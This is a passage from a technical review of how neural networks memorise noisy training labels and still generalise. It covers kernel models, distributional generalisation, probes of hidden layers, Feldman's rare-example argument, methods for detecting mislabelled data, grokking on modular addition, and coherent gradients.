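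The cars are also an easier case than ordinary label noise. They form a separate group, so a network can fit their labels with features that cats and dogs lack, and the test set contains no cars. Ordinary label noise affects the classes the network has to recognise. The team therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 other cats and dogs instead of the cars. About half of these labels were right by chance, so the noise rate was about 10%.

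At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Their test error then rose less than that of the shallow networks, but for some architectures it still ended visibly above its lowest level. With cross-entropy and altered images, test error stayed close to its lowest level. So the evidence that late memorisation does little damage is strong for the cars and a little weaker for the more realistic case.

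### A model in which fitting every label is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed the rules-and-facts model to find out whether fitting every label can ever be better than stopping early. The model comes from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026). In the version they analysed, the inputs lie at random on a high-dimensional sphere and form no clusters. A fixed vector w defines the rule, with a true label of +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. A fraction ε of the training labels (the "facts") are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, so the noise rate is ε/2.

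The learner is a kernel method whose kernel k(ρ) depends only on the cosine similarity ρ of two inputs. In many dimensions, two different inputs have a cosine close to 0, while an input has a cosine of 1 with itself. Only the kernel's behaviour near these two values matters, and two numbers summarise it:

shared part = k′(0)

private part = k(1) − k(0) − k′(0)

The shared part carries information from one example to others, but it can represent only linear rules. The private part links each example only to itself, so it can fit any label without changing predictions for other examples, as the fourth premise requires.

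Once the learner has fitted every label, it makes the same predictions on new inputs as a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty's strength is the private part divided by the shared part, because a larger private part leaves less of each label for the linear rule to fit. The best strength is the variation in the labels that a linear function cannot explain, divided by the variation that it can. With ε = 0.2, a linear function can explain 2(1 − ε)²/π, or about 41%, of the variation, so the best strength is about 1.45.

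The kernel k(ρ) = e^(−η(1 − ρ)) produces all three regimes for different values of η. The table assumes ε = 0.2.

| η | Private part ÷ shared part | Test error during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | Falls, then rises, so early stopping helps |
| 1.59 | 1.45 | Falls until the end and reaches the lowest value possible for any of these kernels at any time |
| 3 | 5.4 | Falls until the end, but stays above the value for η = 1.59 |

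In this model, fitting every noisy label can be better than stopping at any earlier point, and can come close to the best that any method could do. Farné and colleagues calculate that, with 10% random labels and 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel of this kind fits every label and misclassifies 20.8% of new inputs, compared with 20.1% for an ideal learner that knows how the data arise.

With more data, every kernel that has a private part learns the rule while still fitting all the labels. When ε = 0.2 and the number of examples per dimension, α, is large, its error is about 0.38/√α, or roughly 4% at α = 100. The ideal learner's error falls faster, in proportion to 1/α.

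The model supports the fourth premise without depending on the first, since its data have no clusters. But it doesn't explain the deep networks. Its kernel is fixed in advance, whereas a deep network learns its features, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training could arrive at a suitable balance. The best ratio also rises sharply with the noise, from 1.45 with 20% random labels to about 38 with 80%, yet their residual networks showed no substantial late deterioration at either level. A single fixed kernel could avoid deterioration at both levels only if its private part were far too large for the lower level.

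Farné and colleagues tested whether trained networks can represent both the rule and the exceptions. They trained networks on 4,916 cats and dogs and 1,228 randomly labelled cars, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the penalty that gave the lowest test error made the network lose many of the cars' labels. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the best penalty preserved all 1,228. Features from a trained two-layer network gave results in between. So a linear layer could recover both the cat-dog distinction and the random labels from the deeper network's features without losing accuracy on one to gain it on the other.

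### Networks that repeat their training errors

Nakkiran and Bansal found much less isolation. Besides the experiment with mislabelled dogs described earlier, they ran one in which they sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and labelled 30% of the cats as objects. Only 3% of all labels were wrong, and the labels did not identify which animals were cats. They trained a wide residual network until it fitted every label. The network then classified about 30% of new cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals hardly changed.

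This result supports the first premise, because the errors stayed among the cats even though the network had never received a label for "cat". But it counts against the fourth. As with the dogs, isolated exceptions should have caused few errors, and even a vote among the 11 nearest cats would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Instead, the network got 30% of new cats wrong, which matches the share of training cats that were mislabelled, so a wrong label in effect has as much influence on new examples as a correct one.

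The pattern holds at other noise rates. Nakkiran and Bansal labelled one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from 0 to 100%. The network's rate of making the same error rose nearly in proportion to the noise rate, whereas a classifier that followed the majority label would almost never make the error below 50% noise and would switch completely to the wrong label above it. They also tried keeping 50% of each class's labels correct and changing 20% to one wrong class and 30% to another. The network's errors on new images had almost the same proportions.

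They call this distributional generalisation, because the network reproduces the distribution of its training labels instead of the most common label. They conjecture that it happens when a network of the same kind could learn to sort new inputs into certain groups from the same number of examples. If it could do so with 95% accuracy, then the distribution of predictions on new inputs, looking only at which group each input belongs to, should differ from that of the training labels by at most 5%. Cats and dogs are such groups for a residual network but not for a fully connected one, which confuses them even when trained on correct labels, and the cat experiment failed with the fully connected network.

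Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, under a mild condition on how often each training example is the nearest one. Gao and colleagues showed that when neighbours share a true label, such a classifier makes errors at the same rate as wrong labels occur in the training set. In Nakkiran and Bansal's result, the rates match separately within each group, such as cats. The conjecture has only experimental support for neural networks, but their resemblance to the nearest-neighbour classifier suggests that they also rely on something local when they fit every label.

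Part of the conflict with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's results disappears because the two teams measured different things. A network could mislabel 10% of new cats, matching the noise rate in its training labels, and still have a test error that never rises, if it was even less accurate earlier in training. But Nakkiran and Bansal also tracked a network as it trained on CIFAR-10. As it fitted more of the wrong labels, it made more of the same mistakes on new images, so stopping early would have helped.

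Training set size may explain the rest. Nakkiran and Bansal used 50,000 images, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used at most 9,216. A network trained on few images may still be learning to tell cats from dogs while it memorises the random labels, so its gains and losses overlap. With many images, it could learn the true classes early, and later training would mostly do damage. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments also differ in the number of classes and in the amount and pattern of noise.

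The repeated errors seem to be mostly specific to each network. If 20% of training dogs were labelled "cat", Nakkiran and Bansal would expect roughly 20% of networks trained on fresh samples of data to classify a given test dog as a cat, and their preliminary experiments support this. Different networks would then make mistakes on different dogs, which would explain why a vote among networks comes much closer to the true labels. Voting sometimes also helped when the networks differed only in random training choices, such as their starting weights. The correct label is still the most common one in the training data, but a single network that has fitted every label does not predict it reliably.

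A related conjecture from the same paper is that two networks trained on separate samples agree with each other about as often as each is right. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) developed this conjecture and found that disagreement between networks also tracks the small changes in test error that come from varying width, depth and batch size. It proves that disagreement equals test error, on average over training runs, if the networks' combined predictions are well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. These results support the idea that a single network's answer resembles a random draw from the plausible labels, but the 2021 paper doesn't test what happens when one group is mislabelled.

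### What the hidden layers retain

A network can make wrong predictions even when its hidden layers still separate the true classes. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a way to check for this separation, and Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, used it to follow networks through training. Their networks ranged from fully connected ones on MNIST to an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The researchers replaced between 0 and 100% of the labels with randomly drawn ones and trained each network until it fitted at least 99% of the resulting labels, or for at most 500 passes through the training data.

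Their probe, a simple classifier that reads the output of one hidden layer, works in three steps:

1. It groups the training images by their given labels, wrong ones included.
2. For each label, it finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the layer's outputs for that group. Together these directions form a flat subspace.
3. It assigns a new image to the label whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the layer's output for that image.

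The probe uses only the same noisy labels as the network. Even so, in most networks trained on partly wrong labels, the probe had higher test accuracy than the network on at least one layer. Early in training, both accuracies usually rose together. As the network memorised the wrong labels, its accuracy fell sharply, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers usually fell less and levelled off higher.

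Ketha and Ramaswamy also built a linear probe and used it to replace the weights of the network's last layer. In many cases this improved the network's predictions without further training. So the earlier layers still held usable information about the true classes, and part of the damage came from how the last layer used it.

Not all of that information came from training, though. The probe already did much better than chance on networks with random starting weights. In some early layers of the residual network, with heavy noise, the probe was more accurate before training than the network itself was at any point. The probe may be using similarities already present in the images. That would still support the idea that the data contain useful groups, but it would be weak evidence about what the network had learned.

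Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared hidden layers without using labels. For each test image, they found the nearest neighbour in one network's features, then looked up that neighbour's rank by closeness in another network's features. Their measure is twice the average rank divided by the number of images. It is near 0 if nearest neighbours in the first network are also close in the second, and near 1 if the two networks' rankings are unrelated. With 2,000 images, an average rank of 100 gives 0.1.

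They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with and without moderate label noise. As the networks became wider, the features learned from noisy and clean labels became almost interchangeable. In the layer that produces the ten class scores, however, two runs on the same noisy labels differed in which images had similar scores, even when the networks were very wide, and the difference grew with the noise. Like the experiment in which Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the last layer's weights, this result indicates that much of the damage is near the output.

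But label noise may have had little effect on the hidden features simply because training barely changed them. Umar and colleagues found that, in very wide networks trained on MNIST, features learned from clean labels became nearly interchangeable with random, untrained ones. Features learned from fully random labels were worse than untrained ones for training a classifier on the true MNIST labels, although the difference shrank as the networks became larger relative to the training set. Memorisation can therefore affect the hidden layers when there is no true pattern to learn.

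### How memorised labels affect new images

Nearest-neighbour copying explains the repeated errors well, but networks do not seem to share a single measure of which neighbour is nearest. *Memorization in image classification* trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, with different starting weights. Each network made confident predictions on new images, but the predictions differed so much between networks that all ten labels were about equally likely for a given image. The predictions would have matched if every network had copied the label of the same training image. Which training images influence a new one must therefore depend partly on the starting weights, which may be why votes among networks remove so many errors.

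The same study found that networks don't memorise examples independently. Each image needed fewer repetitions when the network had more unrelated images to memorise. The number of passes needed to fit 95% of the labels followed the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of training images. For random labels, a was 34.7 and b was about 75,000, so 3,125 images took about 59 passes and 50,000 took about 36.

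Larger datasets also allow more weight updates per pass, which could explain this. But with random labels, the number of passes still fell when the batch size grew with the dataset, keeping updates per pass roughly constant. When random pixels replaced the photographs and the batch size grew in the same way, the advantage disappeared for larger datasets. The cause is unknown, but the idea that the network stores each wrong label separately is too simple.

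In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured how closely a network's predictions depend on the particular wrong labels it has seen. Their measure is 0 if an example's given label gives no information about the prediction beyond what the true class gives, and 1 if the prediction fully determines the given label. In 89 runs with fully connected networks on MNIST, the measure rose on the training images as the networks memorised their labels, but stayed near zero on new images.

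That last result follows from the experiment's design, so it isn't evidence for isolation. The wrong labels for the new images were drawn at random after training, so no network could have predicted them from the images. A network that labelled 30% of new cat images as dogs would also score zero. The measure can detect whether a network has memorised its training labels, but not whether this has damaged its other predictions.

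Runs in which every training label was chosen at random from the nine incorrect digits were more informative. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The networks had learned which digit each image was not, and they applied this shared pattern to new images. A majority vote and a copied nearest label would both produce this result, because no training image of a seven is labelled "7". The experiment shows that a pattern common to a whole class can survive memorisation, but not how much each memorised label influences its neighbours.

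## Telling a mislabelled example from a rare correct one

The cluster explanation treats an example whose label differs from those of similar examples as an exception and probably a mistake, but some exceptions are correctly labelled. For example, a hairless cat may look more like a small dog than like any other cat in the dataset. Such a cat forms a cluster of one, and a network can learn its label only by memorising it.

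### Why refusing to memorise can be costly

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accurate learning can require memorisation when much of the data belongs to rare kinds. In Feldman's model, the data come from N subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. Each has a single true label, which the learner often cannot work out from the other subpopulations. Some subpopulations are much more common than others, but the learner does not know in advance which ones.

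Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once among n training examples. Its expected share of future data is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E is the average over subpopulations. The chance of appearing exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is an average frequency weighted by that chance. Feldman proves that, when all labels are correct, a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ for every once-seen example that it gets wrong.

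For example, suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training examples are each the only one of its kind, and each represents 1/50,000 of future data. A learner that does not fit them can lose up to 5,000/50,000, or 10 percentage points, of accuracy. If it guesses at random among ten classes, it gets about a tenth of them right and loses about 9 points.

Feldman also calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. For ten classes, not fitting these examples raises the error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15%.

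Many lone examples, meaning those that are the only one from their subpopulation in the training set, may barely improve accuracy when fitted. In another of Feldman's cases, half the data come from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from far rarer ones with frequency 1/n². With n = 50,000, the training set contains about 9,200 lone examples of the first type and 25,000 of the second. Fitting the first group can improve accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, while fitting the second adds almost nothing. The learner can't distinguish the two groups, so it has to fit both to get the improvement. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, ignoring lone examples barely reduces accuracy, even when there are many of them.

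The argument also applies when some labels are wrong, but the loss from not fitting a lone example is then multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that its label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. With two equally likely classes and 20% of labels wrong, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the maximum loss in the first example falls from 10 points to 6. Fitting every lone label is still the best strategy, even though a fifth of them are wrong. But when a mislabelled example has many similar examples with correct labels, the learner can infer the true label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

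### What memorised examples contribute

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this theory on real images. They measured how much more often a network predicts an example's label when that example is in its training set than when it is not. A value near 1 means the network predicts the label only if it has trained on that example. Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs, so they trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and compared those that had seen an example with those that had not.

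About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The images with high memorisation values included unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, so the useful examples must have outweighed the harmful ones, although the difference of 0.8 points is modest.

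Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly by looking for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct prediction on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. As the theory predicts, these memorised examples mainly helped the network with a few similar images.

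Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the dataset. The strongest pairs, fewer than a fifth of the total, were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Feldman and Zhang also chose the training images because they matched this particular test set, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy less on new images. But a kind of image that makes up 1/50,000 of the data has only about an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images, so the search must have missed many useful examples.

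### What unequal clusters change

Unlike the cluster explanation, Feldman's argument gives a reason to fit exceptions. If most lone examples have correct labels, the training settings that fit them all will give the best test accuracy, and memorising the wrong labels is a side effect.

A lone mislabelled example violates two assumptions of the theorem on early stopping. Li and colleagues require clusters of roughly equal size, with only a small fraction of wrong labels in each. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, states that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful rare ones at training time. Feldman's argument supports this only for lone examples. When a cat is labelled "dog" but a thousand similar cats are labelled correctly, the data contain evidence against the wrong label.

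Whether that evidence affects training depends on how tight the clusters are. If we added one unrelated picture to the tight cluster of ten cats, gradient descent would fit that picture at a rate of 1, compared with 9.91 for the cats' shared pattern and 0.01 for their wrong labels. The network would have fitted the picture almost completely after 500 steps, while the wrong labels would not take over until about step 4,700. In the diffuse example with a million dimensions, the rates for a lone example and for a wrong label differ by only about 0.1%, so no stopping time can separate them.

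Memorising a hairless cat is useful only if it changes the predictions for other hairless cats, a condition that Feldman calls coupling. This condition is also in tension with the fourth premise, that fitting an exception changes little elsewhere. Both can hold if members of a group are moderately similar. Suppose their similarity is 0.3, which is low enough (below 3/8) that fitting one mislabelled cat does not change the answer for another ordinary cat. A new hairless cat has only one relative in the training set, so its score might start near zero, and fitting that one example raises it to about 0.3, which is enough for the right answer.

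Correcting for noise is also harder when examples are rare. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) extends Feldman's model to inputs that appear several times, each with a separately drawn noisy label. Two standard corrections very probably give better predictions than memorising the labels when an input is frequent, but they have a substantial chance of giving worse ones when it is rare.

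### Low-loss selection

Networks usually learn correct labels before wrong ones, so a common way to find wrong labels is to look for examples with a high loss early in training. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks together, and in every batch each network picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* points out that such methods typically need the noise rate, which is rarely known in practice.

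Networks also learn rare examples late. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, trained networks on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, whose subclasses ranged from 500 images down to 32. When a network learned an image depended strongly on the size of the image's subclass. A high loss can therefore mean that an example is rare or that its label is wrong.

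*Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) uses food pictures paired with text and makes half the labels wrong. About 11% of the correctly labelled examples had a loss above the median for the whole training set, so a method that kept the half with the lowest loss would discard them all. The paper's own method, which also checks the pictures and the text separately, kept 56% of these difficult examples. Difficult examples are not always rare, but this shows that a second source of evidence can save many that would be rejected on loss alone.

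*CARE* (2026) argues that using one threshold for every class also rejects too many correct examples from small classes, where predictions are less certain. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that standard methods for correcting labels, rather than discarding them, become less accurate on small classes and can introduce new errors.

### Neighbour checks

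Another approach compares each label with the labels of similar examples. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, train a preliminary network on the noisy data, with or without a small set of trusted labels. They use the scores this network gives to each class to find each example's k nearest neighbours, and remove any example whose label differs from the most common label among those neighbours. They then train a new network on the rest.

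With 5% of the data trusted, this method matched or beat the competing methods on CIFAR-10 when wrong labels were random. It did worse when each class had one fixed wrong label, as we would expect from the voting argument. In a two-dimensional simulation, accuracy rose as the wrong labels moved further apart.

Bahri and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the check flags exactly the labels that differ from the more probable one, except on inputs where the two classes are almost equally likely. But the proof assumes that the density of inputs never falls below some positive level. Every region then eventually contains many examples, so the theorem doesn't cover the lone examples in Feldman's model. With k = 10, a correctly labelled hairless cat fails the check if most of its ten neighbours are small dogs. Even four hairless cats fail if each has the other three and seven dogs as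 neighbours.

The check can also miss wrong labels if the network has already memorised them. Feldman and Zhang trained new final layers on features from a network that had seen all of CIFAR-100. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that memorisation had already moved the memorised images close to others with the same label. A neighbour check would therefore tend to approve them. Bahri and colleagues suggest that people could review the flagged examples instead of deleting them automatically, which would give reviewers a chance to keep correct but unusual ones.

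### Selecting central examples

Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec (2020), in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*, choose a smaller training set, or coreset, using the gradients of the loss. Similar pictures with correct labels should push a network's weights in similar directions, while random wrong labels push them in scattered ones. Their method, CRUST, repeats these steps throughout training:

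1. It groups the training examples by the class that the network currently predicts.
2. Within each group, it chooses a set of central examples S that approximately minimises Σᵢ min d(i, j), where the sum covers all examples i, the minimum is over chosen examples j, and d is the distance between two examples' gradients.
3. It gives each chosen example a weight equal to the number of examples it represents, and blends it with one of those examples at random.
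4. It trains the network on the result.

The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels. CRUST used half of the training set. Forward correction adjusts the loss using estimated noise rates, and INCV uses cross-validation to select examples before co-teaching.

| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | 85.1% | 76.0% | 34.8% |
| Co-teaching | 89.1% | 82.1% | 16.2% |
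| INCV | 89.7% | 84.8% | 52.3% |
| CRUST | 91.1% | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On 66,000 web images with real label errors, CRUST reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for INCV. When half the labels were wrong, a coreset of 70% of the examples contained at least two-sevenths wrong labels, and the network eventually overfitted them. A coreset of 30% left the network too little to learn from.

The accompanying theorem guarantees that the network classifies every chosen example correctly if the coreset represents the full dataset well enough and its noise rate is below the limit in Li and colleagues' theorem. This guarantee does not prove that the selection removes wrong labels, and it does not cover the examples left out.

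Mirzasoleiman and colleagues report no separate results for rare correct examples, but their selection rule does not automatically discard such examples. Suppose one example is at the centre of 99 others, each 0.01 units away, and another is 1 unit from all of them. After choosing the central example, the best second choice is the isolated one, because it reduces the total distance from examples to their nearest chosen example by 1, while any other choice reduces it by at most 0.99. But the rule would choose an isolated mislabelled example for the same reason.

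*TailedCore* (2025) describes this trade-off in anomaly detection, where training sets meant to contain only normal items can include defective ones. A method that filtered out defects also removed rare classes, while one that selected the most varied examples kept both the rare classes and the defects.

### Training on a second set of examples

Maini and colleagues propose a test to distinguish mislabelled examples from rare correct ones. They split the data in half, train a network until it fits the first half completely, and then continue training on the second half alone. If a cat in the first half is mislabelled, the second half contains many similar cats with the correct label, so the network soon forgets the wrong one. The second half contains little that contradicts the label of a rare example, so the network forgets that label more slowly. They prove this for a linear classifier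 on diffuse clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels wrong, ranking examples by how early the network forgot them placed a mislabelled example above a correct one 94% of the time, compared with 74% when ranking by how late it learned them. Ranking by the network's average confidence during ordinary training did slightly better, at 95%. The main advantage of using forgetting time is that the correct examples it wrongly flags matter less for test accuracy. Without added noise, removing the examples the network forgot first hurt accuracy less than removing random ones, while removing those it learned last hurt more.

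The experiment with rare subclasses did not test examples that were the only ones of their kind, because even the smallest subclass had about 16 images in each half. If such an example is mislabelled, the second half provides no evidence against its label. The method also depends on the learning rate, since a network trained on the second half in very small steps may forget nothing.

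## Explanations that do not need clusters

Training examples could outweigh wrong labels without forming clusters if they reinforce one another in some other way. Modular addition, where Liu and Lu saw networks fit wrong answers first, is a hard test of this idea because similar inputs never share a true label.

### Neighbours that never have the right answer

Because the network receives each of the 113 numbers as a separate symbol, two different sums have cosine similarity 1/2 if they share a number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. The nearest neighbours of 3 + 5 are therefore the 112 other sums that begin with 3 and the 112 others that end with 5. None of these 224 neighbours equals 8, and each wrong answer occurs exactly twice among them, once in each group.

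A vote among the neighbours therefore always fails when all the labels are correct. If 80% of labels are wrong at random, the right answer still appears, on average, on fewer of the 224 neighbours than each wrong answer does (1.6 versus 1.99). Sums with the same answer share no number, so their cosine is 0.

### Learning to add from partly wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, tested whether networks can learn the rule anyway. They used 97 numbers, which gives each sum 192 neighbours, and trained on half of the 9,409 possible sums, with 35% of the training answers redrawn at random. The network had 500 hidden neurons that square their input, and trained for 2,000 full-batch steps on the squared error. They varied the weight decay, which continually pulls every weight towards zero.

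| Weight decay | Agreement with training answers | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Between 65% and 100% | Near 100% |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Falls to chance | Rises to 100%, then falls to chance |

Without weight decay, the network fitted the wrong answers and still added correctly on new sums. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the true answer even for the mislabelled training sums. The network first fitted nearly all the training answers, then learned to add, and only afterwards dropped the wrong answers, so stopping early would have prevented this correction. The late rise in accuracy on new sums is another case of grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described on small datasets of this kind in *Grokking*.

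Doshi's team also looked for the neurons responsible. They measured how far a single wave dominates a neuron's weights with

Σ u_k⁴ / (Σ u_k²)²,

where u_k is the strength of frequency k. The value is 1/97 if all frequencies are equally strong and much higher if one dominates. In the network without weight decay, the neurons fell into a high group and a low group. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons one at a time destroyed the memorised wrong answers and left accuracy on new sums high, while removing the highest-scoring ones did the opposite. Liu and Lu had less success with removing neurons, but they worked with ReLU networks and often with more noise.

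With too much noise or too little data, the networks in both studies memorised their answers and failed on new sums, but they may still have learned part of the rule. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracts only the shifts of the waves from ReLU networks trained under heavy noise and uses them to build idealised networks. The idealised networks reach 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original networks. Their design supplies the form of the solution, but the shifts had to come from training.

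The waves work because squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b. The other terms cancel across many neurons with different shifts. What remains of the score for an answer c is the average of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97)

over the frequencies k. This is 1 when c is the right answer and close to 0 otherwise. Every correctly labelled sum supports these same waves, whichever numbers it contains, so the wrong answers lose a vote across the whole table instead of a vote among neighbours.

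### Gradients that reinforce one another

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposes a more general account of such votes. Suppose two examples can each reduce their loss in two equally good ways, one private and one shared. The total gradient is then

g = g₁ + 2g_shared + g₂,

so the weights move twice as far in the shared direction. Such changes also depend less on any single example. If one example were missing, the others would still push the weights the same way, which is why the changes should carry over to new data. Wrong labels mostly produce private directions, so the network fits them later.

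The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Chatterjee clipped the c largest and c smallest per-example gradients in each batch of 100 MNIST images, separately for every weight, so that a few examples could not move a weight on their own. With c at 2 or more, the network's agreement with the training labels never exceeded the share of labels that were correct, whereas ordinary training fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones. But with strong clipping, accuracy eventually peaked and fell, and the network should also learn rare correct examples more slowly.

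Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, used a version that needs less computation on ImageNet. It takes the median of the gradients from three small batches instead of their average. When they replaced half of the images with random pixels, the network learned the real images and hardly any of the random ones, while a network trained the ordinary way learned both.

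They also measure how many examples, itself included, an average example helps at a given step. For m examples with gradients g_i, the measure is

‖Σ g_i‖² / Σ ‖g_i‖².

Coherence measures how many of a sample's m examples benefit, on average, from a small training step on one of them. It is m if all the gradients are identical and 1 if they are at right angles to each other. In a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, coherence was about 20 during most of the learning in a 50-layer network and peaked at about 40. With random pixels, it was only one or two. When half of ImageNet's labels were random, the correctly labelled examples were more coherent than the wrongly labelled ones, and the network learned them faster. But high overall coherence does not guarantee generalisation, because AlexNet, an older network, also reached 40 on random pixels. The difference from real photographs appeared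 only when coherence was measured separately for each layer, where it was near 1 in the first layer on random pixels.

Clusters are a special case. Under squared error, the measure is the average learning speed of whatever the network still has to fit. For the ten ginger cats with kernel values of 0.99, it is 9.91 if all the labels are correct. If two are wrong, it starts at 3.57 and drops to 0.01 once the network has fitted the shared part. The values 9.91 and 0.01 are the two learning speeds calculated earlier.

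Modular addition gives a very different value. Suppose a linear classifier initially gives all 113 answers the same probability. A step that lowers the loss on one correctly labelled sum by 1 unit raises it by 1/224 on each of the sum's 224 neighbours and doesn't affect the other sums, even those with the same answer. On the complete table, the gradients cancel exactly. On a random half of it, each example helps only 0.5 examples, compared with 1 if the sums were unrelated. Coherent gradients can therefore explain how networks learn modular addition only if the gradients start to agree after the hidden weights have changed.

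Chatterjee and Zielinski describe one way that could happen. In a network with two layers, a weight in one layer grows in proportion to the matching weight in the other, so a small advantage for a shared feature compounds. In their example with four training points, the measure stays at 2.5 for a linear model but rises to nearly 4, its maximum, when they add a layer. However, they tested the theory only on images, and it does not explain why real photographs produce gradients that agree. Clusters may be one reason. Carbonnelle suggests that neurons' tendency to specialise in particular clusters could help explain how coherence relates to generalisation.

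### Slowly varying functions first

Another explanation is that networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) measured simplicity by frequency. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. This may be partly because a rapidly changing output requires large weights, which take time to grow.

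The team then trained the network to distinguish two MNIST digits after adding noise to the target values in the form of a wave, β·sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the image vector, β is the strength of the noise and k is its frequency. The network fitted low-frequency noise readily, which made its predictions on new images worse. It fitted high-frequency noise only late in training. Its error on new images reached a minimum before then, and making this noise stronger barely raised that minimum.

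A scattered wrong label in a tight cluster is fast noise, since the label has to change and change back within a short distance. The true label is constant across the cluster, so it varies slowly. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 fitted slow noise almost immediately but had not fitted the fastest noise after 250 passes through the training data. As training went on, the network's output varied more slowly along paths between images of the same class and faster along paths between classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks, as we would expect if they were grouping images into clusters.

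Modular addition doesn't fit this account in its raw inputs, because changing either number always changes the answer. The rule is simple only once the network represents numbers as waves, and the network doesn't learn it first. The results with weight decay better fit Wilson's weaker claim that training can eventually favour a simple solution without having to find it early.

Chatterjee and Zielinski used photographs to test the idea that a network starts with a simple boundary and refines it. If it does, the images it learns late should lie close to the final boundary and be enough to locate it. They collected 500,000 ImageNet images that a network reliably learned late, and another 500,000 that it learned early. A network trained on the late group classified only 17% of new images of the early kind correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on the early group. What a network learns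 from one group therefore carries over poorly to the other, which fits many separate patterns better than one boundary. However, the late group probably contains more ambiguous and mislabelled images, which would also lower the 17% figure.

### A few shared directions

A fixed kernel can also separate a rule from wrong labels when the inputs have no clusters. It does so in the rules-and-facts model, whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. On n training inputs in d dimensions, a linear rule can produce only d independent patterns of scores. When n = 4d, these patterns capture, on average, only a quarter of the squared length of a vector of random labels. The private part of the kernel fits the other three quarters without affecting predictions on new inputs.

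The formulas of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also show what happens to the noise inside the shared patterns. When the kernel has fitted every label, it uses only a fraction

s / (s + b)

of what an ordinary linear fit would take from a pattern, where s is the pattern's strength in the data and b is the private part divided by the shared part. With four examples per dimension, s lies between 1 and 9. At b = 1.45, the best value when 20% of labels are random, the fraction is 41% for the weakest pattern and 86% for the strongest. Weak patterns are the ones in which noise would do the most damage.

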